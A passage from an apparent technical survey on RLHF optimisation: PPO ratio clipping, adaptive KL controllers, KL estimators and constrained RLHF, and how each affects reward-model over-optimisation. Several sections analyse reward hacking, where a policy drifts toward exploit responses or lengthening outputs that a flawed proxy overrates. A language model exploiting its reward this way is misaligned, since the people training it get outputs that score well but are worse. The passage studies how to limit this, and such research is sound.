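PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, so the policy soon differs from the one that wrote the responses. Let $\rho_t$ be the current probability of a token divided by its probability when PPO sampled it. For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the gradient has the following effects.

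| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | None |
| Negative advantage | None | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

For example, if a token has an old probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, its own gradient stops raising its probability once it reaches 0.12. If other updates have pushed the probability down to 0.07, the token's gradient still raises it.

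At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio should be 1, so clipping has no effect. It matters more as PPO takes more or larger steps on the same batch. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. Many systems generate responses with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences between the two can move the ratio away from 1 before the first step.

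### The previous policy and the initial policy

Ratio clipping limits movement away from the policy that generated the current batch, and that reference changes each round. A token with an initial probability of 1 per cent that grows by 20 per cent per round reaches 95 per cent after 25 rounds. At that one position, the policy is then more than 4 nats from its starting point. A KL penalty towards the initial policy grows as the policy moves away from it, but ratio clipping applies the same limit in every round.

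Limiting the size of each policy update can leave the gold–KL curve unchanged. Mirror ascent, for instance, penalises each step for its distance from the current policy but stays on the tilted path. Ratio clipping is different because it stops the growth of each token's probability at the same factor, whether the advantage is large or small.

In the three-answer example, ratio clipping can have the same effect as clipping the normalised reward. If each round raises the probabilities of both the good answer and the exploit by the permitted 20 per cent, the exploit doesn't become more likely relative to the good answer, and gold reward at 0.33 nats is again 0.74 instead of the tilted policy's 0.53. This protection ends once the good answer's probability is too high to rise by another 20 per cent.

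This frontier shift requires updates large enough to reach the clipping limit. With smaller updates, clipping has no effect and natural-gradient training stays on the tilted path. Clipping would also limit how much an update raises the probability of a rare answer that deserved its high score.

Gao and colleagues described PPO's built-in restraint on each update as an implicit penalty on the KL divergence from a recent policy. They did not know why this penalty appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

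One possible explanation, suggested by the three-answer example, is that an explicit penalty leads an ideal optimiser to the tilted policy, while clipping can hold back the responses whose probability is growing fastest. But Gao and colleagues made their remark in passing and did not compare runs with and without clipping. The explanation also requires clipping to be active often enough to affect the result.

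### Experiments that removed clipping

In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss in each batch on average, for every combination of dataset and model. When they removed it from PPO, the reward curve hardly changed and, if anything, rose slightly. They concluded that the policy changes so little between batches that large, harmful updates are rare.

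Ahmadian and colleagues removed value clipping and ratio clipping together and never removed value clipping alone, so the two could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) had found that value clipping noticeably affected learning in traditional reinforcement learning tasks.

The curves again show the training reward model's score against training steps, and Ahmadian and colleagues state that they did not study over-optimisation. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with reference responses:

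| Win rate (%) | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |

GPT-4 is a separate judge, so these win rates come closer to measuring true quality. But they don't isolate the effect of clipping, because vanilla policy gradient also fixes the GAE parameter at 1. Ahmadian and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest test reward for each method, so the comparison isn't at equal KL distance either.

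Wu and colleagues plotted reward against KL distance with and without clipping. Their method, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and uses the difference between the responses' rewards, so it needs no value network. It clips pairs of responses instead of single tokens. Once training has shifted the relative odds of the two responses toward the higher-reward one by more than a set amount, the pair's gradient becomes zero.

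On a dialogue task, clipping improved the reward–KL curve, mainly early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. The benefit was greater at higher learning rates. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' result, because clipping has little effect when each update is small.

Wu and colleagues plotted reward from the model that training maximised, so this improvement is in the proxy–KL curve. In the same experiments, they varied the KL penalty coefficient from 0.02 to 0.2. A larger coefficient also improved the curve slightly, but reduced the final reward by more. Gao and colleagues saw a similar gain in proxy reward from the KL penalty, but no corresponding gain in gold reward. Clipping could have just as little effect on gold reward.

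Another of Wu and colleagues' results suggests that a better proxy–KL curve can sometimes mean better responses. They compared P3O with a version of DPO that trains on fresh responses. The two policies had almost the same average proxy reward, but their KL distances were 9.8 for P3O and 12.0 for DPO. DPO won 49.5 per cent of direct comparisons by proxy reward but only 45.4 per cent when GPT-4 was the judge, so GPT-4 slightly preferred responses from the policy with the smaller KL distance. The two algorithms differ in more than clipping, so the result doesn't show that clipping caused the improvement.

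*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the clipped objective with an unclipped one. The baseline, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLOO's reward rose quickly and then levelled off while its responses grew longer, which the paper interprets as reward hacking. With the unclipped objective, reward rose gradually and length stayed stable.

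The new objective may simply have moved the policy more slowly, which a plot of response length against KL distance would help to check.

### Clipping and coverage

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study what clipping adds when PPO already has a KL penalty towards a recent policy. They focus on coverage, which measures how readily a policy produces the highest-scoring responses. They construct a problem where the initial policy gives the best response at least one time in six, but ordinary gradient ascent makes that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even while average reward rises. A KL penalty towards the initial policy doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to improve much.

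Their remedy is to penalise distance from the most recent policy in each round, as mirror ascent does. They analyse a simplified PPO with this penalty but no ratio clipping. For a class of policies built on fixed features, a strong enough penalty keeps all probability ratios within constant bounds. The algorithm then finds a near-optimal policy without an exponential number of steps, and adding clipping brings no further benefit.

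For more general policies, the KL penalty may not keep the ratios small. A response with a positive reward and a ratio of 50 then counts as much as 50 responses with the same reward and a ratio of 1, so a few samples can dominate the batch. Clipping limits their weight, so a reliable update needs fewer samples. Huang, Jiang and colleagues therefore treat clipping as an addition to the KL penalty.

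The clipping band in their analysis is much wider than usual. With their choice of penalty, ratios can range from $e^{-2}$ to $e^{2}$, or about 0.14 to 7.4. This is the narrowest band guaranteed not to clip each round's target policy. To guarantee the same with the usual upper limit of 1.2, the penalty would have to be about 11 times as strong.

A small experiment fits this analysis. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* compares standard PPO with versions that have KL penalties towards both the initial and the current policy. Standard PPO had an average reward of 9.07, while the version with two penalties reached 9.52 without ratio clipping and 9.58 with it. Win rates against the initial policy were 81 per cent for standard PPO, 88 per cent for two penalties without clipping, and 90 per cent with it. With both penalties, clipping therefore made little difference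 to average reward. These rewards were not compared at equal KL distance, so they don't show whether clipping changes the reward at a given distance.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues assume a single, correct reward. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the "best" response may be an exploit, and a method that preserves coverage keeps that exploit easy to find. In the three-answer example, ordinary gradient ascent happened to protect against the exploit, and such a method would remove that protection.

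### Limits on probability instead of ratio

Yao and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100, but hardly any probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves almost a fifth of the total probability to other tokens, yet the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range.

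The difference in KL distance is just as large. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the first change adds 0.004 nats and the second adds 0.43, over 100 times as much. Ratio clipping would stop the first change long before it was complete but permit the second. This matters for a gold–KL curve because the same clipping band can allow very different KL distances, depending on which tokens the policy changes.

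DPPO, an earlier method, instead limits the absolute change in a sampled token's probability. With a limit of 0.15, a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.16 in one round, while ratio clipping would stop it at 0.012. A probability of 0.99 can fall only to 0.84, compared with 0.79 under ratio clipping. Yao and colleagues' method, DRPO, keeps this kind of limit but reduces the gradient smoothly as the change in probability approaches it. Beyond the limit, the gradient reverses and pushes the probability back, whereas ordinary clipping only stops pushing it further away.

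The tests used about 13,000 mathematical problems and a program that checked the answers. DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods in all six settings. Ratio-based methods were often unstable, especially with low-precision arithmetic. Training with no limit sometimes worked well, but its performance dropped in three settings, and in one case accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The form of the limit can therefore affect both stability and final accuracy.

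These experiments used no learned reward model, so they don't provide a curve of gold reward against KL distance. Faster growth of rare tokens should often help when the answer checker is accurate, because a rare token that earns reward usually belongs to a correct solution. But the same token might begin an exploit if the reward model is flawed, and DPPO would let its probability rise sixteenfold in a single round.

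## Adaptive KL control

Clipping restrains the policy update in each round of PPO, but the policy can still move far from the initial policy over many rounds. Adaptive KL control raises the KL penalty coefficient when the KL distance from the initial policy is above a chosen target and lowers it when the distance is below.

### The controller

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described the version that later papers cite. Runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues originally added the controller so that they could compare runs at similar KL distances.

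If $\beta_k$ is the penalty coefficient at update $k$, the rule is

$$e_k = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_k - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{k+1} = \beta_k\,(1 + 0.1\,e_k).$$

The controller clips the relative error at 20 per cent in either direction, so one update changes the KL coefficient by at most 2 per cent.

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1 and the KL distance is 9 nats. The section on gold-reward experiments estimated that a run settles at roughly $0.09/\beta^2$ nats, which is 9 nats here. The table assumes that the policy moves to its new settling distance as soon as $\beta$ changes.

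| Update | KL distance | Relative error | After clipping | Old coefficient | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1000 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 8.65 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.1020 | 0.1040 |
| 3 | 8.32 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.1040 | 0.1061 |
| 7 | 7.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.1126 | 0.1147 |

The coefficient has to reach about 0.122 for the KL distance to settle at 6 nats. It rises at the maximum rate for six updates, until the KL distance falls below 7.2 nats. After that, the remaining error shrinks by a little over a fifth with each update.

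A real policy takes many gradient steps to respond to a change in the coefficient, and the controller keeps changing it in the meantime. At the start of training the KL distance is close to zero, so the coefficient falls by 2 per cent per update. After 50 updates it has fallen to 36 per cent of its starting value, and the policy may overshoot the target because the penalty is so weak. Doubling the coefficient from there takes 35 updates. A run that overshoots and comes back traces a hook-shaped curve on a plot of reward against KL distance, like the one described in the first section.

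### Fixed coefficient, KL target and hard stop

A hard stop ends training the first time the KL distance reaches a limit. The three methods fix different things.

| | What the experimenter fixes | What varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | The price of each nat | The final KL distance |
| KL target | The approximate KL distance late in training | The coefficient, and how long the policy stays near the target |
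| Hard stop | The KL distance of the final policy | The number of training steps |

The first two rows differ in how they respond to a change in reward scale. With a fixed coefficient, doubling all rewards quadruples the resting distance in the rough estimate. A controller would double the coefficient and bring the run back to the same distance. It would also remove the confound described in the section on whitening, where dividing advantages by $\sigma$ changed the effective coefficient of a separate KL penalty.

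None of the three methods finds the KL distance at which gold reward peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, that distance was greater for larger proxies, so a KL target that suits one proxy can be too high or too low for another.

### Movement at constant KL distance

A hard stop freezes the policy, whereas under a controller PPO keeps sampling responses and updating the policy after the policy reaches the KL target. Many policies have the same KL distance, and the policy can keep moving among them towards higher proxy reward.

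If the optimiser has followed the tilted path, no such movement is possible, because the tilted policy already has the highest proxy reward at its KL distance. A hard stop and a controller then lead to the same policy. But the PPO runs of Monteiro Paes and colleagues had proxy rewards far below that maximum, so there was plenty of room for such movement.

Ziegler and colleagues found that longer training raised the training reward at a given KL distance. They trained a 124-million-parameter model to maximise a sentiment classifier's score, and estimated the best possible score at each KL distance by reweighting samples from the initial policy. After 2 million training samples, PPO was well below this estimate, but more training largely closed the gap. The classifier was both the training reward and the measure of success, so the result doesn't show what happens to gold reward.

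In the three-answer example from the section on the path of optimisation, suppose ordinary gradient ascent reaches a KL distance of 0.33 nats, and an ideal controller then holds it there while training continues. The policy would move down this table, in which every row has that KL distance.

| Useless | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy | Mean gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.205 | 0.786 | 0.009 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
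| 0.203 | 0.777 | 0.020 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.208 | 0.752 | 0.040 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.219 | 0.721 | 0.060 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.235 | 0.686 | 0.079 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The last row is the tilted policy. As the run approaches it, proxy reward rises by 0.04 and gold reward falls by 0.24, whereas a hard stop would have kept gold reward at 0.77. The policy moves slowly because the exploit is rare at first. Moving from the first row to the third takes more than ten times as long as reaching 0.33 nats, so an experimenter who ended the run soon after it reached the target would miss most of the decline in gold reward.

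Gold reward can also rise. If the third answer were as good as its proxy score implies, gold reward would rise from 0.80 to 0.84 along with the proxy. Gold reward could also rise if a policy that had drifted towards a stock phrase stopped using it and shifted towards better responses at the same KL distance.

The controller controls only the average KL distance over all prompts, so the policy can also move further on some prompts and less far on others. In the whitening section's example of a narrow and a wide prompt, a policy at 8 nats on both could gain proxy reward by moving further on the wide prompt and less far on the narrow one. Its gold reward would fall if the variation in proxy reward on the wide prompt were entirely reward-model error.

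We should therefore expect proxy reward to keep rising for a while after KL distance levels off. Gold reward could rise or fall, and a fall is more likely if the proxy badly overrates some rare responses. In Gao and colleagues' fixed-penalty sweep, gold reward levelled off along with KL distance, which is some evidence against a large fall.

In the sweep, the KL penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at equal KL distance. This doesn't support Lambert's more favourable claim that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance but may require more training steps to get there.

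To test how continued policy movement at a fixed KL distance affects gold reward, researchers could train one PPO run to 10 nats and make three copies of the policy. They would freeze the first copy, train the second on the proxy under a controller with a target of 10 nats, and train the third under the same controller with the gold model as its reward. If gold reward falls in the second copy and rises in the third, the likely cause is the proxy's errors rather than general damage from longer training. The test would need several seeds and KL targets on both sides of the distance where gold reward peaks. Researchers should also measure KL distance on separate prompts, because a controller that acts on noisy estimates may keep them closer to 10 nats than the true distance.

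### PPO with and without the controller

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed APA, an alternative to PPO, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. In a side experiment, they compared PPO with adaptive KL control to PPO without a KL penalty, using a 125-million-parameter model, a dialogue dataset and one random seed.

Without the KL penalty, reward settled at a high level but KL distance grew much larger. With the controller, which started from a coefficient of 0.05, reward began to fall midway through training. Zhu and colleagues explain that the policy had moved so far from the initial policy that the KL penalty dominated the reward.

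This can happen quickly. In an invented example where the policy stays at a KL distance of 30 nats against a target of 6, a hundred updates raise the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.36. The penalty at that distance grows from 1.5 points of reward to 10.9. Moving the policy back towards the initial policy can then increase the penalised reward more than improving its responses would. The coefficient keeps rising until the distance falls below the target.

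Zhu and colleagues blame the adaptive KL controller for PPO's occasional drops in performance, which were worse in smaller models. However, they also report instability without the controller. Their experiment has no run with a fixed KL coefficient, so it can't separate the effect of adjusting the penalty from the effect of having a penalty at all.

The reward in these plots comes from the same model that training maximised, so a fall in it doesn't necessarily mean that responses got worse. If the policy had already passed the peak in gold reward, pulling it back could have raised gold reward while proxy reward fell.

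A controller also doesn't guarantee that a run ends near its KL target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* describes PPO training for particular writing styles, with adaptive control and starting KL coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4.

The 2024 paper excludes every run that ended above 20 nats, because large KL distances had tended to coincide with repetitive reward hacking. This also hides how often the controller failed to limit the policy's KL distance.

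### A different way to handle the penalty

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* introduces an algorithm, KLQ, that builds the penalty into its value estimates. For a token $a$ after the text $s$, KLQ predicts the value

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a\mid s)} + V(s).$$

Rearranging this expresses the policy as a tilted version of the initial policy, with $Q$ in place of the reward. Fitting $Q$ to the observed returns therefore updates the policy at the same time. The paper also proves that an idealised KLQ makes the same updates as a modified PPO with KL penalties for moving away from both the initial and the previous policy.

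Because KLQ handles the penalty differently, it might have a different trade-off between reward and KL distance. The experiments tested this by training 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue with a range of fixed coefficients, and plotting each run's final proxy reward against its final KL distance. KLQ and PPO gave very similar results.

Both curves went up and down even after smoothing. With exact optimisation, the curve could only rise, because lowering the coefficient increases both KL distance and proxy reward. The dips must come from noise or incomplete training. A controller might have helped, since it could have brought repeated runs of both algorithms to the same few distances.

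The judge model's preference for KLQ's responses, mentioned in the whitening section, appeared at every coefficient tested. If the preference is real, two algorithms can have the same proxy–KL curve and still differ in quality. But the judge compared runs with equal coefficients, not equal KL distances, and a win rate from 32 prompts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

### How the penalty enters the gradient

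Two programs with the same coefficient, or even the same KL target, can still train different policies if they calculate the penalty differently. Let $w = \pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$ for a response sampled from the current policy. Three common estimates of KL distance are

$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w.$$

A program can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting gradients. In both cases, the penalty's gradient is the average, over sampled responses, of $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ times a weight. A positive weight lowers the response's probability, and a negative weight raises it.

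| Current probability ÷ initial probability | $k_1$ in reward or $k_2$ in loss | $k_3$ in loss | $k_3$ in reward | $k_1$ in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −99 | 94.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 1 |

The first column of weights gives the correct gradient of KL distance. PPO usually puts $k_1$ in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. With $k_1$ in the loss, every response has the same weight, so the average gradient is zero and the penalty only adds noise. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems this way, and its training curves were nearly identical to those of a run with no penalty. A controller would make this worse by repeatedly raising a coefficient that does not reduce the distance.

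With $k_3$ in the reward, a response that has become 100 times rarer gets a large penalty, which makes it rarer still. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that training with this setting collapsed.

GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. The weight then never exceeds 1, however common a response becomes. For whole responses, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[(1-w)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{init}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{init}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

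This is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the initial policy to the trained one. That divergence heavily penalises dropping responses the initial policy often gave, but only lightly penalises making a rare response common. The optimal policy under this penalty is no longer the tilted policy. It is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)/(c - r(y))$, where the constant $c$ depends on the coefficient.

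In the three-answer example, if we put $k_3$ in the loss and choose the coefficient so that the usual KL distance is again 0.33 nats, the exploit has a probability of 0.153, against 0.079 for the tilted policy. Proxy reward is 0.78 instead of 0.84, and gold reward is 0.16 instead of 0.53. A controller with the same target would therefore produce a much worse policy with $k_3$ in the loss than with $k_1$ in the reward.

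Language models choose one token at a time, which adds another difference. When the penalty is part of the reward, an early token also bears the cost of the KL distance that later tokens add. A separate loss for each token ignores that effect. Of the four settings that Shah and colleagues studied, only $k_1$ in the reward gave an unbiased gradient of the KL distance between whole responses. (They did not study $k_2$.)

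They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematical problems, using fresh samples for each update. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, but unstable at several coefficients with $k_1$ in the loss. The unbiased setting gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Liu and colleagues compared $k_2$ and $k_3$ in the loss at the same coefficient and found that $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the initial one. Both studies used checkable answers for training, so their results can't show how the choice affects gold reward when a reward model is flawed.

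These gradients are also valid only if the responses come from the current policy, which is no longer true after PPO's first step on a batch. PPO's probability ratio corrects for this when the penalty is inside the reward, but Liu and colleagues point out that programs with a separate KL loss usually leave the ratio out of that loss.

### Current use

KL penalties remain common where training uses a learned reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as a typical part of RLHF. Some recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites one that trains PPO on rule-based rewards with no KL term, and another that removes the term from GRPO-style training so that the policy can move far from its starting point. The paper also argues that a KL limit does not address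 the underlying problem, because training still maximises the same faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies.

Some researchers still use the controller. *ClaHF* (2026), a method for training text classifiers with PPO, adjusts its coefficient to hold KL distance near a target. Other researchers change the coefficient on a schedule. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), dividing the coefficient by the current training round number worked notably better than keeping it fixed, though not as well as resetting the reference policy. Such a schedule loosens the penalty however far the policy has moved from its starting point, whereas a controller loosens it only when the measured distance is below the target.

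## Constrained RLHF

Constrained RLHF fixes a level of proxy reward and keeps KL distance as small as possible, whereas adaptive KL control fixes a KL distance and lets proxy reward rise as far as it can. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* for rewards with several components. Each component may stop being useful at a different level, which they call its proxy point. Raising the proxy reward beyond that point lowers the evaluation score.

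### Finding the proxy points

The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read a snippet of conversation and wrote the next utterance. Two proxy rewards compared its text with the real next utterance. METEOR measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both utterances the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

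Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other text metrics instead of a gold model. Three measure overlap with the real utterance and three measure diversity. The researchers looked for an evaluation score that training on either proxy would eventually lower, and did not try to imitate human ratings.

To find the proxy points, they trained PPO on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, using five seeds per reward. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the proxy reward and KL distance grew. They also pooled the ten runs and, because the two rewards are correlated, fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both. The surface peaked at an intent reward of 0.48 and a METEOR reward of 0.23, which differed from the peaks in the separate runs.

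### One update of the multipliers

Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average of reward $i$ under the policy and $\tau_i$ for its proxy point. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu\ge 0}\ \left[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\big(J_i(\pi)-\tau_i\big)\right].$$

Each multiplier $\mu_i$ is the weight on one reward, and training adjusts it along with the policy. The derivative with respect to $\mu_i$ is $J_i-\tau_i$, so a minimising step raises the weight on a reward below its target and lowers the weight on one above it. The adaptive KL coefficient works much the same way, with the KL target as its threshold.

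If the rewards must equal their targets, the multipliers can also be negative. In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues pass each one through the tanh function, which gives a weight $w_i$ between −1 and 1. With $N$ rewards, PPO then uses the combined advantage

$$\hat A = \Big(N-\sum_i w_i\Big)\hat A_{\text{KL}} + \sum_i w_i\,\hat A_i,$$

where $\hat A_{\text{KL}}$ is the advantage for staying close to the initial policy.

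Suppose both multipliers are 0.5, the step size is 10, and the current averages are 0.44 for intent and 0.25 for METEOR. The slope of tanh at 0.5 is 0.79, so the intent multiplier rises by 0.31 (10 × 0.04 × 0.79) and the METEOR multiplier falls by 0.16 (10 × 0.02 × 0.79).

| | Target | Current average | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| METEOR | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
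| Closeness to initial policy | – | – | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The next policy update weights intent more and METEOR less. If METEOR stayed above its target for long enough, its weight would become negative and PPO would lower the METEOR score.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the rewards that the sampled responses received to measure each shortfall, rather than the value network's predictions. Those predictions were inaccurate early in training and could make it look as if the policy had already reached a target.

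### The variants and their results

| Method | What it maximises | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO baseline | Sum of the rewards with fixed weights | KL distance at most 0.5 |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the initial policy | Each reward at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the initial policy | Each reward equal to its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Sum of the rewards with fixed weights | Each reward at or below its proxy point, KL distance at most 0.5 |

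μ-PPO can stop weighting a reward once it reaches its target, but training on the other reward may still carry it further. ξ-PPO pulls it back. All-PPO has conflicting aims, since it maximises the same rewards that its constraints hold down.

Over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had higher evaluation scores than the PPO baseline, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead of μ-PPO. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the baseline's reward weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. Under μ-PPO, intent kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why μ-PPO scored lower than ξ-PPO. All-PPO scored lower than both, probably because its multipliers and rewards oscillated more.

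ξ-PPO remained more stable than PPO in runs three times the usual length, with three seeds. One ξ-PPO run became unstable after about twice the usual length, when METEOR dropped below its target and the evaluation score fell. The PPO baseline's weights had been tuned for the shorter runs, so the comparison supports the argument that fixed weights suit only one training length. However, stopping PPO at the original length would have avoided the later decline.

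Setting the targets 10 per cent too low made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower, while setting them 10 per cent too high led to over-optimisation. Ten per cent is a large change here because, in the single-reward runs, intent ranged from roughly 0.44 to 0.50 and METEOR from 0.18 to 0.23. The raised targets of 0.53 and 0.25 were above anything those runs had reached. If the policy can reach neither target, both weights approach 1 and the weight on closeness, $2-w_1-w_2$, approaches zero, which leaves PPO without a KL penalty.

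Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead algorithm. The algorithm keeps three candidate pairs of targets, trains the policy towards each with ξ-PPO and measures the evaluation score there. It then tries to replace the worst pair, starting with a pair on the opposite side of the other two. The run took 256,000 steps, while ten trial runs and a final run of ordinary PPO take about 1.4 million. The search achieved a strong evaluation score, although some searches found only a local optimum.

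With BLEU as a third reward, the search again beat tuned PPO, using a third of the steps. BLEU is one of the six metrics in the original evaluation score, so unless BLEU was removed, training directly optimised part of that score.

### One reward chooses a stopping place

With a single reward, the policy that reaches a given proxy reward at the smallest KL distance is a tilted policy. For an exact optimiser, reward targets, penalty coefficients and KL targets therefore all give policies on the same path. Changing the reward target moves the policy along the gold–KL curve but doesn't shift the curve.

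PPO does not follow this path exactly, so a proxy point measured in one kind of training may be wrong for another. Moskovitz and colleagues measured the point in runs without a KL penalty, then used it as a target for training that minimises KL distance. These two kinds of training may produce different policies at the same proxy reward, and gold reward may peak at a different proxy reward in each.

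The three-answer example from the section on the path of optimisation shows how large this error can be. Under ordinary gradient ascent, gold reward peaks when proxy reward is about 1.00, so an experimenter would set the target there.

| Policy with proxy reward of about 1.00 | KL distance (nats) | Exploit's probability | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
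| Smallest KL distance | 0.61 | 0.142 | 0.43 |

If training then minimises KL distance while holding proxy reward at 1.00, the policy moves from the first row towards the second. It replaces some good answers with a mixture of exploits and useless answers that has the same average proxy reward and is closer to the initial policy. Gold reward falls by more than half, although proxy reward never exceeds its proxy point. On the tilted path, the correct target would have been about 0.78.

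The error would matter less if gold reward depended mainly on KL distance, as in Gao and colleagues' penalty sweep, because gold reward changes little with KL distance near its peak. The size of the error therefore depends on whether the policies that minimise KL distance rely more on exploits.

### Several rewards also choose a direction

With two rewards, the policy that meets both targets at the smallest KL distance is

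$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\mu_1 r_1(x,y) + \mu_2 r_2(x,y)}.$$

The ratio of $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ sets the direction the policy moves, and their overall size sets how far it moves. Policies with different ratios can have different gold rewards at the same KL distance, so learning the weights can shift the frontier.

For an invented example, suppose that the two proxy scores are independent and normally distributed under the initial policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting with weights $a$ and $b$ raises their averages by $a$ and $b$, at a KL distance of $(a^2+b^2)/2$. Let the gold score of a response be

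$$g = r_1 - \frac{r_1^2}{2} + r_2 - \frac{r_2^2}{6}.$$

Average gold reward then rises by $a - a^2/2 + b - b^2/6$, so the proxy points are 1 for $r_1$ and 3 for $r_2$. The table compares equal weights with weights in the ratio 1 to 3.

| KL distance (nats) | 1 | 2.25 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold gain, equal weights | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.14 | −0.34 |
| Gold gain, ratio 1 to 3 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 1.66 |

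Stopping early can't close this gap. With equal weights, even the best checkpoint gains only 1.50, because $r_1$ passes its proxy point long before $r_2$ reaches its own. Constrained training would find the 1-to-3 weight ratio and stop at 5 nats, with a gain of 2.00. But PPO with fixed weights in that ratio could reach the same policy by stopping at the same distance. The frontier shifts because constrained training changes the combined reward, which a stabiliser is not meant to do.

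Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the scores also moves the proxy points. If the two scores in this example have a correlation of 0.5, training on $r_1$ alone also raises $r_2$ by half as much. Gold reward then keeps rising until $r_1$ has gained 1.38, because the improvement in $r_2$ offsets the early damage from $r_1$. Training on $r_2$ alone gives a proxy point of 2.57. Using these two values as joint targets raises gold reward by 1.90 instead of 2.00.

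### What the comparison with PPO leaves open

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did well because they learned the policy and the weights together. They note that in constrained problems, fixing the weights at their optimal values may not lead to the optimal policy. Here, the sum of the weighted rewards and the closeness to the initial policy has only one maximiser when the weights are fixed, the tilted policy above, so an exact optimiser would not have this problem. Changing the weights during training may still help a neural network trained on noisy samples. To test this, researchers could fix the final weights from a ξ-PPO run in a new PPO run and plot both runs' evaluation scores against KL distance.

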